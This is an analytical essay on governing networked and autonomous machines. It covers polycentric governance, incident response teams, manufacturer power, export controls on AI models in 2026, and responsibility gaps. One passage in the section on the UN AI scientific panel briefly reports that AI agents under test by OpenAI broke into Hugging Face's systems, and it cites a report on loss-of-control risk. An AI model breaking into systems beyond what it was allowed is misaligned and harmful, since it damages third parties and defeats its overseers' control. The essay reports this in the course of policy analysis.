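Their model is climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and cities and companies can make pledges alongside governments. Carr and Lesniewska partly credit shared science for this shift. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collates published research in a form negotiators can use, so governments that disagree about who should pay can at least argue from the same figures.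 The cyber experts had no equivalent because each relied on advisers at home. Carr and Lesniewska suggested a UN adviser on digital technology as a possible first step towards one.

The climate model has had mixed results since then. In its 2025 *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept all their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under current policies. Both estimates are above the Paris Agreement's goal of well below 2°C. Projections were higher before the agreement, but solar power has also become much cheaper since, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement. Sharing the science did not keep the US, the country with the largest historical emissions, in the process. It left the agreement for the second time in January 2026 and announced in the same month that it would also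 leave the IPCC.

*Governing the Climate in the Paris Era* (Steig, 2025) examines the shift from binding targets to voluntary commitments. Its subtitle includes "organized irresponsibility", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for arrangements in which many people contribute to a danger and nobody has to answer for it. The same can happen with an IoT system that has a dozen suppliers.

The comparison also fails on measurement. Governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, which have the same effect wherever they are emitted, but insecurity has no such unit. An IPCC assessment also takes several years, during which a device may receive dozens of updates and its manufacturer may then go out of business. Carr and Lesniewska accept that the IoT cannot follow the same path as climate policy. The strongest part of their proposal is the modest idea of giving negotiators a common source of technical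 advice.

### What makes governance polycentric

In 1961, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues called American cities "polycentric" because many independent bodies shared the work of governing them. Reformers at the time wanted to merge these bodies. Elinor Ostrom later tested that idea on the police by comparing small departments with large ones that served similar neighbourhoods. The small departments usually patrolled and answered calls at least as well, but they often relied on larger agencies for services such as crime laboratories, so the best size depended on the task.

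Ostrom's later work, which won a Nobel prize in 2009, was about shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Users can exhaust these resources by each taking a little too much, but Ostrom found many places where they had made rules and kept them for generations. Groups whose rules lasted usually had clear membership, let members help make the rules, checked compliance, and punished first offences only mildly. Larger resources needed several layers of organisation. Governments helped users by recognising their right to organise, and sometimes harmed them by overriding their rules.

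Shackelford's *Governing the Internet of Everything* applies Ostrom's methods to networked devices and the people who live with them. Many bodies are already involved in governing a home camera, for example.

| Body | What it decides about the camera | What it can do if others ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Default settings, length of support, who controls the account | Disable the camera or end the service |
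| Standards body | How the camera identifies itself and exchanges data | Nothing directly, though other firms may refuse products that do not conform |
| Internet provider | Whether an infected camera stays online | Isolate or disconnect it |
| Emergency response team | Who receives a warning | Publish the warning |
| National regulator | Whether shops may sell the camera | Fine the seller, order a recall or ban sales |

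Ostrom's conditions only partly hold here. An internet provider can start with a warning and cut the connection later, the kind of graduated penalty that worked in fishing villages. But fishermen could see each other's boats and had to keep living together, whereas the owner of an infected camera and the victim are strangers. The group also has no clear boundary, since anybody can connect a camera.

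Brass and Sowell (2021), in *Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things*, propose keeping the regulator and connecting it to the network operators and security teams who see attacks as they happen. The regulator has legal power but learns more slowly than these groups, which cannot compel manufacturers to do anything. Brass and Sowell would therefore plan in advance how they share knowledge. The regulator would set a standard, the operators would report which devices attackers were exploiting despite it, and the regulator would revise the standard in response.

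This argument is more persuasive than a general call for cooperation because it specifies what each side lacks. It also gives the state a larger role than some advocates of polycentric governance would like. Brass contributed to Carr and Lesniewska's thinking, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the idea.

### Emergency response teams

The best working example of governing through many bodies is the network of teams that respond to computer security incidents. In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers, and their administrators had no common place to report what they saw or get a fix. The US government soon paid for a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Other countries, companies and universities set up similar teams, and in 1990 some of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and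 Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members around the world.

Suppose a team in Brazil finds cameras in Poland flooding a Brazilian bank with traffic. It works out which networks the cameras use and sends the cameras' addresses to Poland's national team. The Polish team passes them to the internet providers, which can match each address to a customer and warn or disconnect that customer. No treaty prescribes these steps. The teams help because they expect to need help themselves, and a team that leaks a confidential warning may not receive the next one. They mark messages with a colour code that ranges from red (for the recipients only) to clear (for anyone).

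Governments have given this network some protection. In 2015, the UN's cyber experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against harming another state's emergency response teams or using a state's own teams to attack others.

The response to the Conficker worm showed the strengths and limits of such cooperation. From late 2008 the worm infected millions of Windows computers, which checked a daily changing list of internet addresses for instructions. A later version generated 50,000 possible addresses a day across the national domains of more than 100 countries. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run domain names formed a working group and blocked or registered addresses before the worm's makers could use them. The group largely kept the makers from taking control of the infected machines, but it had no power to make owners clean their computers, and millions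 still carried the worm years later.

Response teams cooperate less "across borders and political chasms", as Carr and Lesniewska put it, than they once did. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export restrictions, and its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Individual engineers may still talk to each other, but the formal network now has gaps where governments are most likely to suspect each other.

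In the case of the fleet that brakes at once, the response team in country B could call its counterpart in country A within minutes to ask whether anyone had seen an intrusion at the manufacturer, a real improvement on not knowing whom to call. But neither team could order the company to send a repair or tell the city's tow trucks whether the vehicles were safe to move.

### How manufacturers govern

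Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *The Internet in Everything* (2020) that manufacturers' choices are a form of governance. Now that the internet controls physical things, where it once mainly carried communication, a decision about a technical standard or a default setting can affect someone's body or home. For example, a company that leaves encryption out of a sensor to save battery power is also deciding how much privacy the sensor's users will have.

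DeNardis concludes that discussions of internet governance, which once concerned mainly telephone and software companies, should include makers of cars, medical devices and household goods. People can't avoid the effects of such products just by refusing to buy them, because tenants use the locks their landlords install and pedestrians walk past their neighbours' cameras.

A manufacturer can use this power without meaning harm. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought the firm behind Revolv, a $300 hub that controlled lights and other home equipment. In May 2016 Nest shut down the servers that the hubs relied on, and they stopped working even though nothing inside them had broken.

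A design choice can also give one member of a household power over another. Nellie Bowles of the *New York Times* conducted more than 30 interviews for *Thermostats, Locks and Lights: Digital Tools of Domestic Abuse* (2018). One woman's air conditioner kept switching itself off, and another found that the code for her front door changed every day. In many such homes, one partner had installed the equipment and controlled it by phone, even after moving out. The software treats whoever set up the account as the owner. A manufacturer could instead show everyone in the home who changed a setting, and give residents a safe way to remove a former partner. Bowles also reported that cutting off an abuser's access can provoke worse abuse, so a reset button would not be enough.

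### An implant without a maker

The clearest case of private ordering over one person's body is the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the California company Second Sight. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small wearable computer, which converted them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. This gave some blind people a rough sense of light and shape. The device was approved in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. The American approval was a special kind for rare conditions, which requires a company to show that a device is safe and probably beneficial, but not to prove its effectiveness to the usual standard. The system cost about $150,000, not including surgery and training.

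*Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reported that more than 350 people had received the implant. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019 to concentrate on a device for the brain, then ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. Many patients learned of this only later, some when they called for help.

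Jeroen Perk, a Dutch patient, broke the wearable computer in November 2020. The company could not repair it, so Perk had to find a replacement elsewhere. Ross Doerr, an American patient, needed a scan to rule out a brain tumour. Doctors wanted to use magnetic resonance imaging, which can be dangerous for people with implants, but could not find out from the company whether it was safe. Doerr had a different kind of scan, which found no tumour.

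In Doerr's case, the patient, the company and the regulator were all in the same country, and its government had full power to make rules. Nobody had attacked the implant. Its approval still did not guarantee that parts or advice would be available after the company stopped supporting it or went out of business.

More cooperation among private bodies might have helped a little. Hospitals could have pooled spare parts, and an industry standard could have let another firm's computer work with the electrodes. But a company close to bankruptcy has no reason to pay for either. A regulator could have required the company to set aside money and deposit its technical documents with a third party before the first operation. The case therefore supports DeNardis's description of where power lies, but it doesn't justify leaving that power with private bodies.

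### The market-friendly version

Some supporters of decentralised governance would leave more to companies. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer recommend "soft law", meaning guidance, industry codes, best practices and other rules that create expectations but are not directly enforceable. They argue that technology changes faster than legislatures can, and that a detailed statute may lock in an outdated design or forbid something useful that nobody has thought of yet. Officials can revise guidance in months. Thierer has long argued that inventors should generally be free to experiment unless someone can show that serious harm is likely.

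*The Resilience Approach to Cybersecurity Policy in the Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2020) applies similar reasoning to networked devices. It argues that uniform top-down rules are likely to fail because the IoT keeps changing and no central official knows enough about it. It also argues that security comes from the interaction of users, researchers, developers, manufacturers and governing bodies, so policy should protect their ability to adapt.

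The argument about knowledge is sound for threats that change quickly, but it does not apply to every rule. A law that prescribed one encryption method might become outdated, but a law against identical factory passwords would not, because attackers have exploited such passwords for decades. The resilience paper also treats the central official as the alternative to its approach, whereas Brass and Sowell describe a regulator that learns from everybody else.

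US policy on driverless cars has tested soft law. From 2017 the federal road safety agency invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. In 2019, after investigating a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board found that many developers had not submitted an assessment and recommended making the assessments compulsory. Voluntary disclosure had worked least well for companies with poor safety practices, whose disclosures mattered most, because they had a strong reason not to publish.

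### Mandates, enforcement and large firms

Critics ask who gave these bodies the right to govern. Nobody elected the members of a standards committee or the World Economic Forum, which set up a council on the IoT in 2019 when governments were making little progress. Advocates reply that the older state forums have problems with representation too. At the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which each country has one vote, large powers lobby governments that have little interest in the matter. Outsiders also have limited access to documents, according to Carr and Lesniewska. These problems do not give a private body the authority to decide what risks strangers should bear. Some public approval still seems necessary for that.

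Private bodies can sometimes enforce rules. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The makers of the main browsers stopped trusting its certificates within days of learning about the breach, faster than any treaty body could have acted, and the company was bankrupt within a month. The browser makers had this power because almost everyone used their products.

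That kind of enforcement depends on concentrated power, which leads to another objection. Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union, argued in a review of DeNardis's book that governance by many private and public participants lets large firms dominate. A small manufacturer or a patient group may be able to take part, but unlike a large company, it cannot send engineers to every committee for years. If the resulting rules suit the large company, it can defend them by saying that everyone took part.

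DeNardis could answer that describing the power of companies is different from approving of it. Ostrom's work suggests a stronger reply: overlapping authorities can check one another, so a firm that captures a standards committee may still have to face a court or a competition authority. These checks only work if some of the authorities are independent of the firm and strong enough to overrule it, so polycentric governance would have a much weaker answer to Hill without capable states.

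### A scientific panel for AI

Since 2025 the UN has been running something close to a test of Carr and Lesniewska's proposal for shared advice, though for AI in general rather than the IoT. That year the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the US and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, a post much like the one Carr and Lesniewska had hoped for, coordinates the panel's secretariat.

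In its first report, published in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found them fragmented, concentrated in companies and rarely tested for their real-world effects. This is a problem for supporters of polycentric governance, because the many centres they call for already exist and nobody has good evidence of how well they work. The panel also recommended evaluating a whole system as people actually use it, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the AI model alone. That advice suits driverless cars, although the report is mainly about general-purpose AI. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, so it cannot advise on autonomous weapons.

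The panel has been much quicker than the IPCC. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published an assessment on 21 September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). In it, the panel suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be only a question of how companies govern themselves, and may now also concern the shared security of states. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, on how countries can build their own expertise, followed in November.

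Some of this speed comes from independence. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, but the AI panel's findings don't need UN approval. This also means that no government has endorsed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such scientific bodies need both political legitimacy and credibility, and lose authority if they cannot balance the two.

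The panel's audience is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. They had the same report but different concerns. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The US took part only at working level. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that states were divided over human rights and offered very little on a forum to keep AI from endangering peace or security. They came closest to agreement on access to the technology.

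Five months is too short to judge the proposal, given that 25 years passed between the IPCC's first report and the Paris Agreement. So far, though, the panel has given governments better information without changing what they want. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the panel will still be producing advice after the forum meant to use it has closed.

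## The case that states already have the tools they need

Many-centred governance can do little about a dominant firm unless some state can overrule that firm. A third group of scholars thinks states already can. A machine nearly always acts on some state's territory. Its maker's offices, its owner's home and the servers that send its updates are on state territory too, so the police of at least one government can reach each of these places. On this view, gaps stay open because the governments concerned do not want to close them, or because they lack the staff, money and knowledge to do so.

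### Territorial control of the internet

The argument took shape in the 1990s, when many enthusiasts expected the internet to escape national law. In 1996 John Perry Barlow published a declaration that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Goldsmith replied in *The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty* (1998) that the internet is a medium, like the telephone, through which people in one real place deal with people in another. A state can regulate users on its territory, the hardware and software located there, and the local effects of what people do abroad.

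Goldsmith accepted that states have limited power to enforce their laws abroad, but pointed out that foreign companies often have a local presence that gives a state leverage over them. In 1997 the European Community was able to impose strict conditions on a merger between Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, two American aircraft makers with no factories in Europe, because both had offices, agents and contracts there. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, a longer article from the same period, Goldsmith noted that a state can also reach people it can extradite.

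Goldsmith and Tim Wu's 2006 book, *Who Controls the Internet?*, collected the evidence that states can enforce their laws online. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr 2007) reviewed the book's nine main examples. In 2000 a French judge ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo replied that it could do this only by removing the auctions for everyone. But it had assets in France that a court could seize, and it removed the auctions for everyone. Governments also pressured local intermediaries, such as internet providers and credit card companies. A firm that offered to store data beyond the reach of any law, on an abandoned tower in the North Sea, failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there.

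One of the nine cases concerns governance by engineers. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had managed the internet's system of names and numbers since 1977 under a US defence contract. In 1998 he asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional root servers, which direct traffic to the right addresses, to treat his server as authoritative. All eight agreed, but Postel gave way after a White House official threatened to sue. The engineers kept their informal authority only as long as the government tolerated it.

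Kerr found the book persuasive against Barlow but thought its examples favoured its thesis, and listed nine that counted against it. One was the Love Bug virus, which a student in the Philippines released in 2000 and which caused billions of dollars of damage. Prosecutors could not charge or extradite the student because the Philippines had no law against releasing a virus. The country passed one within weeks, too late for that case, which suggests that a state could close at least this gap alone.

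Kerr proposed four factors that decide whether a law will work online, and they are just as useful for machines.

| Factor | Driverless taxi fleet | Cheap home cameras | Home-built attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law must influence | A few companies with permits and local staff | Many sellers, some of them only reachable through online shops | One determined person |
| How much compliance it needs | Almost complete, since one bad update can block a city | Partial, since fewer insecure cameras mean weaker attacks | Complete, since one drone can kill |
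| What enforcement costs | Little, if officials can suspend a permit | A moderate amount, for testing and customs checks | A lot, because the parts have ordinary uses |
| Who is ahead technically | The company, which knows its software better than the regulator does | The regulator, for well-known faults such as shared passwords | Whoever adapted last |

The taxi fleet is in most respects the easiest to govern. Unlike a web page, a taxi is a physical object that the police can tow. But a regulator with the power to close a company may still be unable to tell whether its next update is safe.

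David Post's *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”* (2002) called Goldsmith's position "Unexceptionalism" because it treats online dealings as no harder for the law than any others. Post thought that scale made a difference, because a legal system can cope with occasional cross-border disputes, but a website has readers everywhere and might have to obey every country's law at once. This is less of a problem for machines that act in one place. Brazil has little reason to regulate how a taxi brakes in Oslo, although the firm that writes the software may have to satisfy both countries.

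### Horses and robots

Frank Easterbrook, an American appeals judge, made the best-known argument for relying on existing law at a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace. He compared the subject to a "law of the horse". Courts have decided many cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and prizes at horse shows, but a student who collected them all would learn less than one who studied the general law of contracts, injuries and property.

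On this view, a delivery robot blocking a pavement is an obstruction, and a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist is a traffic accident. General rules are already in force when a new product appears, and they avoid the difficulty of defining "autonomous".

Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, answered in 1999 that lawyers can learn a general lesson from cyberspace, which is that software constrains people much as law does. If a driverless taxi's software does not recognise a police officer's hand signals, a law requiring drivers to obey them has no effect at that junction. A court can deal with the consequences later, provided someone can show what the software did and it is clear under liability law whom to sue.

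Easterbrook's argument is strong against statutes that merely restate an existing duty for robots. It is weaker where no general rule provides what is needed, such as an emergency contact for a city to call when a fleet stalls.

### Great powers as rule-makers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that some states can influence the rules others write. Without that influence, jurisdiction over their own territory would not help states much if each wrote different rules. Drezner defined a great power by the size of its domestic market and its ability to withstand economic disruption from outside, which at the time meant the US and the European Union. When these two agree on a standard, most other states adopt it, because their exporters need American and European customers and because the great powers can threaten reluctant states. When the two disagree,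 the result is rival standards or a "sham" standard that states sign but don't enforce.

Drezner included companies and international organisations in his account, but largely as bodies to which great powers delegate work and from which they can take it back. The Postel episode fits this account well. If Drezner is right, the committees and response teams that supporters of polycentric governance admire are less independent than they look. The theory is less reassuring now that China has a market of comparable size and often wants different rules.

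In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford describes how rules can spread without threats or negotiations. A company that must meet a strict EU rule to sell in Europe will sell the European version everywhere if making two versions costs more than making one. It may then ask its own government to adopt the rule, so that domestic competitors bear the same cost. The EU's data protection directive, an early case mentioned in Kerr's review, changed privacy practices in the United States.

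Bradford thought a market's rules spread abroad only under five conditions. The market must be large, its officials must be able to enforce the rules, and its politicians must want strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and splitting production between markets must be costly or impractical. The EU's rule on phone chargers met all five. It required new phones to have a USB-C socket from the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023. The EU has since used its market power to set security rules for connected products in general, through the Cyber Resilience Act.

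The condition about splitting production is the one that may not hold for autonomous machines. Unlike a socket, which is part of the hardware, software can behave differently in each country at almost no cost. In 2019 Tesla restricted its driver-assistance features in European cars to comply with a UN regulation on steering, while American cars kept the fuller version. European rules are therefore more likely to spread if they cover sensors, chips or how a company organises its engineering than if they cover settings it can change by region.

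### How market access changes the payoffs

In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to require secure devices, each did better by not complying, whatever the other did. Now suppose that a state that complies also refuses unsafe imports, and that losing those sales costs the other state 3.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
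| **A does not comply** | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A complies, B now gets 2 by complying and only 1, down from 4, by not complying, so complying has become B's best reply. But if A does not comply, B still gets −2 by complying and 0 by not complying. The Prisoner's Dilemma has turned into something like Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the parties want to cooperate as long as they expect each other to.

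Let q be the probability B assigns to A complying. For B, complying is worth 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, and not complying is worth q, so B should comply if q is at least two thirds. If losing A's market cost B 8 instead of 3, a probability of one quarter would be enough.

A state with a large market can remove the doubt by passing a law first. Once A's law is in force, B can see that A complies, and B's best reply is to comply too. A then gets 2 instead of 0, without a treaty or a world government to impose fines.

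The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used a similar method. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and every member of the UN eventually joined. Cheaper substitutes and help for poorer countries also contributed.

One of the calculation's three assumptions is that the first mover's market is large. Suppose losing B's market would reduce A's payoff by only 0.5. If B complies first, A gets 2 by complying and 3.5 by not complying, so A does not comply and B is left with −2. A small state that complies first may therefore take a loss without getting others to follow.

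The calculation also assumes that the importing state can detect unsafe goods. If customs officers catch only half of them, the expected loss falls from 3 to 1.5, and a state that does not comply gets 2.5, which is again more than the 2 it would get by complying. Compliance is worthwhile only if officers catch more than two thirds of unsafe goods. That detection rate is realistic for a shared factory password but much less so for a rare fault in a driving system.

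Finally, the goods have to cross a border. A country's own armed drones never pass through foreign customs, and an update can change a vehicle long after it has been imported. A manufacturer in B could also keep its access to A's market by exporting secure cameras while still selling insecure ones at home, which criminals could use to attack websites in A. The market access condition protects A fully only if B's manufacturers find it easier to make all their cameras secure than to make two versions, which is Bradford's point about splitting production.

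### The export order of June 2026

States can also restrict what leaves their territory. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Yahoo had also withdrawn a product for everyone in 2000.

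The government feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on both models four days later, and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

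This is good evidence that governments can sometimes keep up with software companies. The department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get an export licence from that moment on, without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the department had to deal with only one company, which was in the United States, ran the models on its own servers, and chose to comply while it argued.

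Some of the speed came from skipping steps that other regulation includes, and a fast decision is less useful if outsiders can't tell whether it was a mistake. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler said that the government had assessed the risk itself. When Commerce lifted the controls, it was unclear why it had changed its position, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

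The legality of the Commerce Department's letter is still unsettled. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies temporarily and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control law.

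Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive only the model's answers, not its code or its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible at first sight. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, so no court decided the question.

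The process was not very open either. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. An executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary system for reviewing new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. But on 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice. The think tank criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August, but they had not published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) set out what was still unresolved about it.

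The action concerned software, and only part of it would apply to machines. The law would be simpler, because a robot in a shipping container is an export in the ordinary sense, but carrying out such an order would be harder. Fable 5 had never left the company's servers, so the company could stop it everywhere, with no direct physical effect. A government could order a carmaker to disconnect its vehicles abroad, but each would first need a safe place to stop, and a fleet that stopped all at once might trap ambulances. Disconnection also would not stop a machine that can run without a connection.

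Similar limits apply to software itself. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot reach them.

### States that cannot use their authority

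The United States could act so quickly because the company was American. If the fleet whose vehicles all brake at the same time had been misbehaving for hours, the government of country A, where the manufacturer was based, could have sent the company a letter like the one Anthropic received. The government of country B, where the vehicles were, could have asked country A to send it.

Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands, all rich allies, called the sudden loss of access a "wake-up call", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. An official French commission had already warned in 2024 of a "one-way dependence" on other countries, as quoted in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024). In India, the shutdown prompted proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a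 year and calls to use Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, think poorer states are often at a greater disadvantage. These states may have full legal authority over systems that run on infrastructure they do not control, and face companies with far more engineers and lawyers than they have. This is a general claim, and individual cases are more mixed.

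A small country can win a trade dispute and still have little leverage over a large one. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the World Trade Organization that American restrictions on online gambling broke trade rules, and won. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Ordinary trade barriers would have hurt Antigua more than the US, because losing Antigua's market would have cost the US almost nothing. The arbitrator therefore let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. Years later Antigua was still asking for a settlement.

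Kenya had more success with a physical device. In 2023 a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI was using metal spheres with cameras to scan the eyes of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans, who received cryptocurrency in return. The company had continued after the data protection regulator told it to stop, but it stopped when the interior ministry suspended the scanning that August. The scans already taken were harder to deal with, and a Kenyan court did not order the company to delete them until May 2025. Much as Goldsmith would have expected, Kenya's territorial power worked faster on the devices than on the data.

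Zipline, a Californian company, has used autonomous drones to fly blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016. The flights need approval from Rwanda's aviation authority, and Zipline needed a country willing to let it operate at that scale, which gave a small state bargaining power. Rwanda had the authority to write its 2018 drone regulations, but it relied for some of the expertise on the World Economic Forum, which companies largely fund.

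If supporters can blame every failure on a lack of will or capacity, no failure could count against their claim that states have the tools. It would be fairer to say that a state has a tool only if it could use it with a budget and staff it might realistically get. By that standard, Kenya had a tool for stopping the scans, but Antigua did not have one for changing American law.

### Pooling markets

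Small states can gain leverage over manufacturers by joining a larger market. Malta alone, with fewer than 600,000 people, could not persuade a carmaker to redesign a car, but it votes on rules for an EU market of about 450 million. A manufacturer that ignores those rules loses access to all 27 member countries. Malta can also rely on tests by larger members' laboratories.

Other regions have found this harder. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it didn't get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force until 2023. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide to AI governance in 2024, but it is voluntary. The EU has a court whose rulings bind its members and regulations that apply directly in all of them, and its governments spent decades building both. A bloc without them may be unable to keep out an unsafe product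 even if it has many customers, because importers can bring the product in through the member with the weakest checks.

A common market also gives its members more power to refuse products than to obtain them. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) describes how European politicians called for more control over AI after the June order. The EU already had some of the world's strictest technology rules, which let it exclude a foreign model but could not make Washington restore one. If the fleet were in an EU city and the government of A ordered the maker to disconnect it, the EU could threaten to close its market, but the taxis would already have stopped.

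## When a machine causes harm, is anyone answerable?

Banning a dangerous machine from a market does nothing for the people it has already injured. They may want money, an explanation, an apology or a punishment, and they will usually look for a person or company that owes them these things. Some philosophers think that a machine able to learn can cause harm for which nobody owes the victim any of these, which they call a responsibility gap.

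### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an event only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so it can do things that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
3. The machine is not responsible either, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
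4. Therefore nobody is responsible for those things.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne recounts one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. Its maker may be able to prove that it will work well in the long run, but cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation. In *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Da Silva quotes a more serious example, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely but have guarded much less against false alarms, which can cause healthy people expense and distress.

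Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander who sends it into battle does not choose its targets, and punishing the weapon is pointless if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because in a just war someone must be answerable for each death. He wrote that killing without this accountability treats enemies "like vermin" (quoted in Königs, *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, 2022).

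The second step does not distinguish between foreseeing a particular injury and foreseeing that some injury will occur. Suppose a company's driverless fleet covers 50 million miles a year, and tests suggest it will injure somebody once every 10 million miles. The company should expect about five injuries a year. If injuries occur independently, the chance of a year without any is e⁻⁵, or less than 1%. The company cannot foresee who will be hurt, or where, but it can be almost certain that somebody will be. That is enough for it to decide whether the risk is acceptable and to set money aside for the victims.

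### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), disputes the first step, arguing that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. If a driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one, the driver is responsible for having taken the risk. A commander who deploys a learning weapon likewise knows that it may kill civilians, even if nobody can say when. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap could still arise if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

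The chapter is less convincing about cars, where it names the occupant as the most obvious culprit. Someone who hails a driverless taxi has no more say in its software than a rail passenger has in the signalling. The company that put the taxi on the road is a better candidate.

Daniel Tigard, who also denies there is a gap, argued in 2021 that responsibility includes several practices besides blame. When nobody can properly be blamed, someone may still owe the victim an explanation. Da Silva objects that an explanation does not obviously meet the need for redress. A family that learns why the software failed may still think somebody should be punished.

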